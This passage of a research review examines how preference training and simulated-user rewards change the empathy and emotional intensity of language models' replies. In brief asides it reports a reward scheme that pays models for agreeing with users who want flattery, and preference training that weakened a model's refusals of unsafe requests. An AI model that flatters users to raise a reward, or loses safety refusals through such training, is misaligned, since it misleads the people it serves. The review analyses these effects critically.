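| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, stage not specified | Replies to 2,000 short dialogues | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | With GPT-4o as judge, DPO added 0 to 9 points to average win rates after SFT |
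| Umucu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1,000 pairs of generated answers | A language model | Empathy rose by 0.03 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 500 scenarios with simulated users | The simulated user | Emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 |

At least three of the four projects started from released assistants, so they measure what further training adds to a model that already has a default way of responding. All the main scores came from language models, which are not consistently reliable at rating empathy.

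### What comparisons add to imitation

Tahir's experiment compares imitation and preference training from the same starting point. Mistral-Large wrote both sides of 100 sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which tries to change how people relate to painful thoughts instead of removing the thoughts. Another model checked each turn, and Tahir rated the finished transcripts and kept the best 50, which supplied 1,250 therapist replies. One copy of the Llama model learned from them by SFT. Another learned by odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a method that Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. It combines imitation and comparison in one loss:

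$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[-\log p(y_c\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a reply. The first term makes the chosen reply more likely, exactly as SFT does. The second term, weighted by λ, makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

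Suppose the chosen reply has an average token probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the ratio is 1.5, and the comparison adds −log(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.51 to the loss when λ is 1. If training lowers the rejected reply's probability to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4 and the comparison adds only 0.22. The first term discourages the model from making the chosen reply less likely, a failure that DPO permits. ORPO needs no frozen reference model. Tahir classes ORPO as reinforcement learning, but the model neither generates replies nor receives rewards during training.

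Each version of the model then held 150 sessions with patients played by GPT-5 mini. A Mistral-Large model fine-tuned on human ratings of synthetic transcripts scored the sessions on the nine-item Therapist Empathy Scale. The average score was 5.76 for the ORPO model, 5.45 for the released Llama model and 4.72 for the SFT model.

ORPO scored 1.04 points higher than SFT, but 0.73 points of that gap arose because SFT made the released model worse. ORPO improved on the released model by 0.31 points, about a third of the standard deviation between sessions. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that imitating a small set of transcripts can damage an assistant's manner than that preference training greatly improves it.

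Tahir suspects that the SFT model memorised surface details of the 1,250 replies, whereas ORPO taught the process of therapy, such as its pacing and reflective listening. When the models had to write out their reasoning before each reply, the SFT model's score rose to 5.07 and the ORPO model's fell slightly to 5.68. These results are consistent with Tahir's explanation but don't confirm it. Tahir doesn't explain where ORPO's rejected replies came from, so it is unclear which differences between good and bad replies the model learned.

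Mistral-Large both wrote the training data and judged the models, which could have biased the scores. This bias cannot easily explain the ranking, however, because the SFT model imitated Mistral-Large's replies most directly and came last. A more serious problem is that the judge may not have distinguished empathy from general competence. Its empathy scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three of its scores for adherence to the therapy. Tahir acknowledges that using one judge for both sets of scores may have inflated the correlations.

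Xie and colleagues trained with SFT and then DPO. Their source data contained 2,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, each with a human reply and replies from four language models. People had rated every reply as bad, okay or good. When the human's and a model's replies were both good, they used both for SFT. When only the model's reply was good, they used the two as a preference pair for DPO.

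In their main experiments, GPT-4o rewrote either the human replies or its own first attempts, using seven different prompts. Averaging the tuned models' win rates against their starting models over the seven prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, gives the following figures:

| Model | Replies that GPT-4o rewrote | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human replies | 67.9% | 75.0% |
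| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own replies | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Human replies | 81.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Its own replies | 93.3% | 93.3% |

An unchanged model would win about 50% of the time, so for Llama with rewritten human replies, SFT accounts for about 18 points of the improvement and DPO for another 7. The average for Mistral in the last row combines very different results. With one prompt, which improved three aspects of empathy in turn, DPO lowered the win rate from 92.4% to 83.6%.

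Individual comparisons are also noisy. Every win rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test dialogues, and a win rate near 70% would then have a standard error of about 3 points. Still, with GPT-4o as judge, DPO raised Llama's win rate for all seven prompts with both kinds of rewriting, which is unlikely to be chance.

The improvement may come from new examples rather than the preference comparisons, because the DPO stage used dialogues that the model had not seen during SFT. Xie and colleagues did not include a control model with further SFT on the chosen replies. They also don't specify whether their "base" models were pretrained or instruction-tuned. A pretrained model might lose many comparisons because it handles requests badly, which would make the win rates a poor measure of empathy.

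When Gemini was the judge, the best tuned versions of Llama and Mistral beat GPT-4o, which had supplied their training replies. All three models answered the same basic prompt, but GPT-4o had written the training replies in response to prompts that asked for more empathy. The smaller models may therefore have learned to show by default a level of empathy that GPT-4o shows only when asked. This result doesn't show whether readers would want that much expressed empathy in every reply.

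### What the pairs teach

DPO can teach a model any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so the pairs show a good deal about what the model will learn. In one of Xie and colleagues' source dialogues, a bag splits and someone's tacos fall on the ground. The human reply, which opens with "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and then sympathises, got the lowest rating from an annotator. GPT-4 wrote that it was sorry to hear about the tacos and understood why the person would be upset, and its reply got the highest rating.

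Under the researchers' rule, these two replies form a preference pair in which the human reply is rejected. Yet mock horror may suit spilled tacos better than condolences do. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to answer minor mishaps and bereavements in the same grave tone. In pairs built this way, a person wrote every rejected reply and a language model wrote every chosen one, so the model being trained can reduce its loss by writing less like a person, whether or not its replies become more considerate.

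Umucu and colleagues generated both answers in each preference pair by having a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safeguards answer each question twice. For the chosen answer, they told the model to use simple terms, prescribe nothing, sound friendly and sympathetic, and write 100 tokens. For the rejected answer, they told it to use complex terms, prescribe supplements or medication, sound rude and cold, and write 200 tokens.

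The chosen and rejected answers in each pair differed in vocabulary, medical caution, tone and length, so a model could learn to prefer the chosen one from its length alone. The contrast is also too easy, because the pairs mostly penalise rudeness, and a released assistant is unlikely to be rude to someone asking about a parent's dementia. Pairs meant to teach attunement would need two kind answers, only one of which suits the person asking.

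The researchers tested the models on 500 other questions. They measured semantic similarity by converting each reply and a reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then comparing the lists. A language model also scored the replies for empathy and factual correctness.

| Model | Similarity to reference | Empathy | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.793 → 0.834 | 0.696 → 0.725 | 0.730 → 0.782 |
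| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.664 → 0.732 | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.522 → 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.778 → 0.821 | 0.707 → 0.756 | 0.706 → 0.755 |

The gains in similarity are not direct evidence of empathy. A curt answer that covers the same facts as the reference can be closer to it in meaning than a kind answer that begins by asking how the caregiver is coping. Only the empathy scores address empathy directly, and they are puzzling. For the DeepSeek and Mistral models, they match the correctness scores to within 0.001, both before and after training. A copying error could explain this, or the judge may have given each reply one overall mark instead of scoring empathy and correctness separately.

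Mismatches between the paper's text and its results table add to the doubt. The text reports that Llama's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but the table gives 0.696 and 0.725. The text also reports that formality, the researchers' stand-in for politeness, increased across models, but Mistral's score fell from 0.964 to 0.856. That fall could mean the training worked, because the paper's example of a chosen answer begins with the informal phrase "I totally get it".

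The researchers' example training prompt includes a standing instruction to start with one compassionate sentence about the user's concern and then explain. Adding such a sentence to every answer could by itself raise an empathy score. A distressed caregiver might appreciate it, but the model would also add it when someone only wanted a day centre's opening hours. The researchers report that the SFT models did worse than the DPO versions but omit the scores, so readers cannot tell how much training on comparisons added to training by imitation.

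### Reward from a simulated user

Wang and colleagues trained a model without preference pairs. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards (RLVER), uses a simulated user. The language model DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user unless stated otherwise. Each simulated user has a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise.

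In each turn, the model being trained writes a reply. The simulator then works out how the reply would make the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation stops when the user reaches the goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes replies from conversations with high rewards more likely.

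RLVER can reward a reply for improving the rest of the conversation, which a person or model comparing only the first replies would not see. For example, when someone is struggling with a eulogy, asking what their father was like may offer less immediate comfort than a warm paragraph but lead to a better conversation.

The released Qwen model scored 13.3 on a benchmark of 100 emotional-support scenarios, and 76% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. After training with an algorithm called PPO, and with instructions to reason before each reply, the model scored 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9, and 9% of its conversations ended below 10. In casual conversation, the trained model scored 62.1, up from 37.8 but still below GPT-4o's 80.9.

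The PPO model trained without reasoning scored 61.7. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained this way tended to settle on safe, uniformly warm phrases such as "You're not alone". They found that models trained to reason produced replies specific to the situation more reliably.

RLVER calls its score "verifiable" in a weaker sense than in mathematics, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. Its simulator derives the score from a fixed sequence of reasoning steps, which makes the score consistent and lets researchers inspect the reasons for it. But the score is a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person feels, so it can be consistent and still be wrong.

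The benchmark score is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the simulated users probably responded to praise, sympathy and advice much as those in training did. The researchers cite earlier evidence that the emotion score correlates with established measures of empathy. However, a correlation found in ordinary models may weaken once a model is trained to maximise the score, just as love reactions became a worse sign of a good reply when Meta trained on them.

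Wang and colleagues also tested their trained model with a more demanding simulated user, who accepted the model's approach less often (33% of the time instead of 52%) and revealed fewer emotions and needs. The model scored 59.6 with this user, compared with 79.2 on the standard benchmark. Much of its skill seems to have carried over, though the researchers don't report the untrained model's score on the harder test. A model trained with the demanding user did worse on that test, scoring 44.7. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

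The main results include no ratings from real people, so they don't show whether people would feel better after talking to the trained model. Some improvement is reasonable to expect, because the released model did so badly and the changes were so broad. According to DeepSeek-V3's judgments, praise and deeper forms of empathy became much more common during training. Advice remained rare, although the user with the unfinished eulogy needs it as well as comfort.

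RLVER rewards replies that give simulated users what they want, which in some scenarios is flattery. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. Agreeing is the easiest way to raise such a user's score, even if a friend would gently question the story. In other scenarios, users want help reflecting on an incident, so the simulator rewards different replies for different people. RLVER may therefore teach attunement better than a fixed preference for warmth would.

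### One model before and after its preference stage

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert illustrates what the preference stage contributes to an assistant with two answers from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. One comes from the model after SFT and the other after DPO.

Both versions give similar information in answer to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version writes about twice as much, with a numbered list, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Its answer is longer even though the developers used a form of DPO designed to control length.

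Lambert argues that such changes matter because presentation helps make an answer useful and enjoyable. He attributes the popularity of the Llama 3 assistants partly to a more entertaining personality. He says answers get longer because training fits the average preferences of many labellers, who tend to find longer answers more thorough, although some users prefer short ones.

The two answers show that the preference stage can change a model's manner considerably while leaving the content much the same. They can't show whether DPO changed how Tülu responds to grief, because a question about machine learning calls for little emotion. Formatting can also affect tone, since someone who has just lost a parent might find a numbered list with bold labels impersonal, however kind the words.

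Besides preference training, the choice of checkpoint can also affect a released model's tone. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those that scored highest on chat benchmarks. Two models with similar preference data could therefore differ in tone because their developers stopped training at different points or valued different skills.

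To test affect stage by stage, researchers could give both versions of Tülu the same messages about bereavements, successes, minor annoyances and practical questions, then judge whether the tone of each reply suits the message. Both versions accept the same chat format, so differences in prompting would not complicate the comparison. The Olmo 3 study described earlier compared stages, but it measured how the model rated imagined situations rather than how it replied to users, and a model that rates a funeral as sad can still reply too cheerfully to a mourner.

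## Why tuned models understate strong emotion

When a user asks a tuned model for fury, despair or elation, the reply often has the right kind of feeling but less of it than the user wanted. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 12 open-weight models set up for conversation, with 1.6 to 27 billion parameters.

### Requests for strong emotion

Each model played a character, such as a 17-year-old Spanish woman called Ana. The prompt described the character's feelings using five levels of valence, from "very negative (unpleasant)" to "very positive (pleasant)", and five of arousal, from "very calm" to "very excited". The researchers avoided raw numbers because they thought models could not turn them into emotional writing. The other speaker followed a script of neutral lines. Each model wrote 250 replies from the description alone and 250 more after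 seeing examples of the emotion, and a regressor scored every reply.

When the models were given only the description, the average correlation between requested and measured affect ranged from 0.00 for Orca 2 to 0.63 for Llama 3.2. All 12 models followed requests for valence better than requests for arousal. Mistral had the largest difference, with correlations of 0.78 for valence and 0.17 for arousal. It is unclear how much of the difference between valence and arousal comes from the regressor. The paper gives the regressor's correlation with human ratings as 0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal, but the introduction describes arousal as harder to predict, so the two figures may be swapped.

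Overall, the replies were more pleasant and less aroused than requested. The researchers then had each of the four best models play both characters in 20-round conversations. Replies from characters with unpleasant emotions were sometimes more than two points too pleasant, and those from excited characters were up to one point too calm. Very pleasant emotions also came out weaker than requested, so the models narrowed the emotional range as well as shifting it toward pleasantness.

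Characters with opposite emotions often grew alike. When one was elated and the other furious, the difference in valence between them fell from 2.0 to 0.2 points in Llama 3 and from 2.2 to 0.2 in Gemma 2, but only from 1.9 to 1.4 in Mistral. In one conversation, Llama 3.2 played both Alex, who was meant to be very negative and very excited, and Marie, who was elated. Alex opened with a complaint about "another disaster waiting to happen". Two turns later, Alex praised Marie's enthusiasm and proposed that they "throw caution to the wind". A calm, neutral partner also made an angry character more pleasant and, in three of the four models, slightly less aroused.

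Some of this convergence may come from conversations that ended early, after which the characters exchanged goodbyes until the 20 rounds were over. Two characters who both keep writing "Ciao!" will get similar scores even if neither has influenced the other's mood. Each pairing also had only ten conversations per model.

Fazzi and colleagues did not test the pretrained versions of these models, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced the mildness. The lean toward pleasantness may predate post-training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, from −50 to +50. A pretrained Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Eight of nine post-trained models also rated gains more intensely than losses overall. Marks and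 Vollberg call the pretrained result preliminary, and numerical ratings do not directly measure the tone of a model's writing.

### How the training pairs limit intensity

Kim and Khalid looked for the cause of the mildness in the data used for preference training. Starting from the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they built their pairs as follows:

1. They took a prompt from EmoBank and added a tag stating the target valence and arousal.
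2. An unchanged copy of the model wrote several candidate replies, usually eight.
3. The regressor scored the valence and arousal of each candidate.
4. Any two candidates whose distances from the target differed by more than 0.2 became a pair, with the closer one as the chosen reply.
5. DPO then trained a small set of added parameters on the pairs.

The distance combines both scales:

$$d(y) = \sqrt{(v_y - v^*)^2 + (a_y - a^*)^2}$$

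Here *v*_y and *a*_y are the measured valence and arousal of reply *y*, and *v*\* and *a*\* are the targets.

Suppose the target is a valence of 0.9 and an arousal of 0. Four candidate replies have valences of −0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.22, all with an arousal of 0. Their distances from the target are 1.00, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.68. Only two of the six possible pairs differ in distance by more than 0.2, and in both, the rejected reply is the one with a valence of −0.10. Training on these pairs therefore teaches the model to avoid slightly unpleasant replies when someone asks for delight, but gives it no example of a delighted reply.

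The real candidates were about as mild as these invented ones. Kim and Khalid found that the most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, about 0.22 from neutral for valence and 0.13 for arousal, on scales that extend to 1. After training, a request for a valence of +1 produced replies with an average valence of about 0.19. The gain, which compares the change in measured affect with the change in the request, was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal.

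A low gain could also mean that the model had trouble reading the tag. Kim and Khalid tested this by replacing the tag's text with learned vectors that represented the target. The valence gain was no higher, at 0.20, or 0.21 when the model first had some supervised training with the vectors. They concluded that the shortfall comes from the training data.

Kim and Khalid then tried to make the data more extreme. EmoBank's sentences are mostly neutral and provide few extreme targets, so they replaced its ratings with targets spread evenly over both scales. They also doubled the number of candidates to 16 and raised the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.2, which makes unusual replies more likely.

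| Model and training data | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Average valence error for extreme requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, EmoBank targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Llama, even targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Llama, even targets and a hotter, larger pool | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 8B, even targets and a hotter, larger pool | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The valence gain rose by about half, to 0.40, which is still far below 1. Half of the increase came from the even targets alone. The other half came from changing the temperature and the number of candidates together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The paper describes the improvement as applying to both models, but it gives no gain for Qwen trained with EmoBank targets, so there is no earlier figure to compare with Qwen's 0.44.

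Arousal hardly changed, with a gain of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.07 across three training runs. This fits the explanation, since even the higher-temperature pool had an average extreme of only about 0.15, so DPO had almost no excited replies to favour. But the regressor's weakness on arousal could produce a similar result.

The chance of sampling an extreme reply depends on both the number of candidates and the temperature. If one reply in 1,000 is extreme, a set of eight candidates has a 0.8% chance of containing one, and doubling the set raises the chance only to 1.6%. If a higher temperature also raises the rate of extreme replies to one in 100, the chance with 16 candidates is about 15%.

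### Replies outside the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies, so training gets no direct signal to make a delighted reply more likely if that reply is in no pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that a step of DPO training leaves a reply's probability unchanged if the reply could never appear in the comparisons.

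They also derive the model that would minimise the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected replies are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_c and π_r are the probabilities of reply *y* among the chosen and the rejected replies. With β = 0.1, the value Kim and Khalid used, DPO multiplies a reply's weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the reply is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected. DPO can thus strongly favour the most pleasant replies in the pool. For a reply found in neither group, the ratio is 0/0, so the data don't determine its weight.

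The theorem assumes that training can change the probability of one reply without affecting others, but in a real network the same parameters produce every reply. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single pair of one-word answers and found that probability often moved to words outside the pair. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals to others reduced its refusal rate for unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%.

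So DPO can make a reply that was never sampled more common, but the developer has little control over which one. In principle, a model that learned to prefer a reply with a valence of 0.22 to one with a valence of −0.10 might write something more joyful than either. Kim and Khalid's results show little sign of this. For the most pleasant request, the trained model averaged 0.19, close to the 0.22 typical of the most extreme candidates.

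Sampling again after each round of training is one way past this limit. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that drawing each new batch from the latest version of the model gives better coverage of good replies, because each round of training shifts what the next round samples. For affect, the first round might make a valence of 0.3 common, and the second could then sample and reward a reply at 0.5. Kim and Khalid did not try this, since they drew all their candidates from the original model.

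Although the models that Kim and Khalid trained rarely produce extreme candidates in ordinary sampling, they can apparently write excited text. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) altered models' internal activity while they wrote. Without this intervention, the models wrote nearly neutral text, with an average arousal of 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. The intervention raised or lowered arousal almost steadily, with little effect on valence. According to Kim, the study included the same Llama and Qwen models that Kim and Khalid trained.

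The candidates may also have been mild because of how Kim and Khalid asked for them. A tag with a target of 0.9 is an unfamiliar instruction, even when a system prompt explains it, whereas "write as if you have just won the lottery" resembles requests the model has probably seen. The learned vectors do not show whether a request in plain words would have produced stronger candidates, because they changed only how the trained model received the target.

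### What the model did before DPO

Kim and Khalid trace the low gain to preference training, but their results don't show that DPO made the model less expressive. Every row of their main table describes a model after DPO, and the appendix adds only the versions with learned vectors. The table therefore shows how much of the gap remains after DPO. To find out whether DPO had widened or narrowed the gap, they would have had to run the same series of requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before DPO.

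A companion paper, *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026), provides part of the missing comparison. It compares several ways of getting the same Llama model to reach a target, using 1,000 EmoBank sentences as prompts.

| Method | Average distance from target | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.138 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Instruction and four examples | 0.122 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
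| SFT on EmoBank sentences | 0.131 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.092 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

DPO brought the replies a third closer to the targets than instruction alone did, and it helped much more than SFT. Because training reduced the distance to the targets and improved the correlations, it probably did not make the model less expressive over this range of targets. However, the comparison with instruction alone may overstate DPO's benefit, because the instruction gave the target as two numbers, the kind of prompt that Fazzi and colleagues avoided.

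The test was also easier than the one used to measure gain. The target for each prompt was EmoBank's own rating of that sentence, so a model that ignored the target and matched the mood of the prompt would have got many answers roughly right. The gain test uses the same prompt with different targets, so matching the prompt's mood doesn't help. The EmoBank targets were also mostly mild. The same DPO model had an average error of 0.092 in this test, but an average valence error of 0.75 when the requests were extreme.

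DPO brought replies closer to the target emotion but made them worse in other ways. Claude rated replies to 120 prompts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Relevance fell from 3.68 with instruction alone to 3.11 with DPO, naturalness from 3.52 to 3.16 and fluency from 4.36 to 4.08. Kim notes that pushing a reply toward an emotion can pull it off topic. One prompt tells a professor to stop relying on intuition and do some basic research. With a target of moderately unpleasant and excited, the DPO model began, "Ugh, I'm so frustrated with the state of academic laziness these days." This is closer to the target emotion than the untrained model's reply, which mildly defended instinct, but a reader might not want either.

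Neither this study nor Fazzi and colleagues' tested people on the same requests. A gain of 1 is the mathematical ideal, but a skilled human writer scored by the same regressor might not reach it. If people asked for the greatest possible joy wrote sentences that scored 0.5, the model's 0.19 would be a smaller failure than it seems. Without that comparison, the gain shows that the model falls short of the scale, but not how far it falls short of people.

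### Neutral summaries

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compares summarisation models before and after preference training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, first with SFT and then with either DPO or PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. They kept only source texts with a clearly positive or negative sentiment and measured the variance of the sentiment scores across the summaries. A lower variance means that the summaries were more alike in sentiment, which the researchers treat as a move toward neutrality.

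| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Reduction from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the variances. The paper states that PPO reduced the variance by 30 to 40% and DPO by 25 to 30%. None of the three PPO settings falls within the PPO range, and only the middle DPO setting falls within the DPO range. The average reductions are 40% for PPO and 27% for DPO, so the ranges may be loose summaries, but they hide how strongly the reduction depends on β.

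Low variance alone doesn't show that the summaries are neutral, because equally angry summaries would also have low variance. Two other results support the researchers' interpretation. At the middle PPO setting, the summaries' sentiment distribution was further from that of the source texts than after SFT (0.145 compared with 0.082, where 0 means identical). Three annotators also judged 50 pairs of summaries and rated the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average expressiveness score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 after SFT. The human ratings matter because sentiment classifiers can fail on machine-written text, as Alsadhan found for emotion labels.

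### The KL explanation

Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words because they are rare and risky. This is hard to reconcile with what the penalty does, which is to discourage the tuned model from moving away from its reference, the supervised model. If the supervised model wrote "deeply concerning" and training makes the phrase rarer, the penalty counteracts that change.

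Suppose a neutral and an emotional summary of the same post start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the neutral one 0.1 higher. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds in favour of the neutral summary by *e*^(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, the odds become 7.4 to 1, so the model produces the neutral summary 88% of the time. With β at 0.20, the odds are 1.65 to 1, or 62%. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more of the emotion.

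The reported variance moves the other way. It is closest to the supervised model's 0.210 under the weakest penalty and furthest from it under the strongest. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order, follows the same pattern, at 35.8 after SFT, 36.2 with the weakest PPO penalty and 37.1 with the strongest. The variance also falls as β rises in DPO, although a larger β should keep the model closer to its starting point.

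Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, so a reversal is possible. For instance, with a weak penalty, PPO might have exploited the reward model in erratic ways that kept the variance high. The labels for β could also be swapped. The paper tests neither possibility, and neither would support its account of the penalty.

The other evidence for the KL explanation is an attribution analysis, which divides the training signal on emotional words into parts from the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping rule (a limit on the size of each update). The positive and negative shares add up to 1 within each part: 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward, 0.18 and 0.82 for the penalty, and 0.25 and 0.75 for clipping. The researchers conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative signal, but 82% is the share of the penalty's own signal that was negative. That figure doesn't show how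 much of the total suppression came from the penalty, and the amount could be small if the penalty's signal was weak overall.

The proposed remedy relaxes the KL penalty on emotional words. According to the paper, it reduced the drift toward neutrality by 18.2% or 21.7%, depending on its strength. In the same table, the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, which would recover 42% or 52% of what PPO had removed. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of percentages differ. It also claims that emotion was suppressed most in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian, but the variances it reports for both are higher than for English. It doesn't report each language's variance after SFT, so readers cannot tell how much any of them lost.

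The reward is a more plausible cause. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that neutral wording may be a safe choice when annotators disagree. For example, if half the annotators would score a summary containing "deeply concerning" +1 and the other half −1, its average would be 0. A plain version that everyone scored 0.2 would win, even though half the annotators preferred the emotional one. A reward model that learned this pattern would push summaries toward neutrality, and the KL penalty would slow that shift. The researchers did not measure how their annotators or reward model scored emotional wording, so this explanation is also untested.

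### Flattening outside the laboratory

Released products also tone down emotion in summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from three AI browsers. The summaries reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of those that did not. The difference was smaller for fear, which the summaries reduced in 21.2% of fearful articles and introduced in 11.7% of the others.

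Positive feeling can weaken in the same way. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change of framing in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. It affected 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 21.2% of those from a small Phi-3 model. Neither study compared a model before and after preference training. A summary also has less room for emotional detail than its source, so shortening alone could explain part of the effect.

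Editing produced the opposite result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had language models revise argumentative essays and counted emotional words before and after. Positive words increased by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%, whereas human editors usually changed each category by less than 5%. This is evidence against a general rule that tuned models remove emotion. It is still compatible with a narrow range of intensity, because "concerned" and "horrified" each count as one emotional word, so a model could raise the count by adding only mild words.

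In fiction, the narrowing affects plot as well as description. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of human narratives but 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories of steady rise made up 4.4% and 13.0%, respectively. The paper suggests RLHF as one possible reason but did not test it. The problem extends beyond GPT-4. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured tension by how hard it was to predict a story's ending from each point in the text. Stories by leading models had the lowest tension of any collection it tested, even when judges using a rubric rated them above professional fiction. A developer who used such judges to choose between stories might therefore reward polished but flat ones.

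### When restraint suits the reader

Low intensity is often the right response. The person who cannot start a eulogy is unlikely to want a model that writes as if it were sobbing. Someone furious with a sibling may be helped more by a calm reply than by one that matches their fury. OpenAI's withdrawn update tended to match it. In Fazzi and colleagues' conversations, the neutral character calmed the angry one, which many readers would call good support if both had been people. Training an assistant to have a gain of 1 would also make it follow every request to write with maximum rage.

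Restraint causes more trouble when the model has to convey someone else's emotion. If residents write an angry letter about unsafe housing and a model summarizes it as residents having "raised concerns", an official who reads only the summary may misjudge how urgent the problem is. News readers might reasonably prefer a calmer account of the facts, but they would still need to know that the people quoted in it were angry.

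Simulated patients are a clearer case. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for palliative care training, argues that emotional authenticity is central to such training and that earlier simulators did little to model how a patient's emotions change. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), participants practised supporting a simulated client who had relatable worries but lacked the ambiguity, resistance and irregular conversation of a person in real distress. The mood of Fazzi and colleagues' angry characters tended to improve over a conversation with a merely neutral partner. If a simulated patient's mood does the same, a trainee may conclude that staying neutral is enough.

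A single conversation can call for both restraint and strong emotion. The person writing the eulogy may want the assistant's own messages to be quiet and practical, but also want a line in the speech to convey how angry they are that their father died at 58. A model that is restrained in its own voice can still write that line, unless training has made strong wording rare in everything it writes. The average scores in these studies cannot show whether this has happened, because none of the studies measured the two kinds of writing separately in the same model.

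## What post-training changes inside the model

Post-training could make a model's replies gentler by teaching it something new about emotion or by changing how it uses what it learned in pretraining. The replies might look the same either way, so researchers have compared the next-token probabilities of pretrained and post-trained models, along with the internal activity that produces those probabilities.

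### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, mainly selects a format for talking to users. The hypothesis comes from the 2023 paper LIMA, in which a model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, gave replies that compared well with ChatGPT's.

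LIMA's evidence was indirect, but Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the change itself in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained version the same question and partial answer, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. They called a position unshifted if the choice ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

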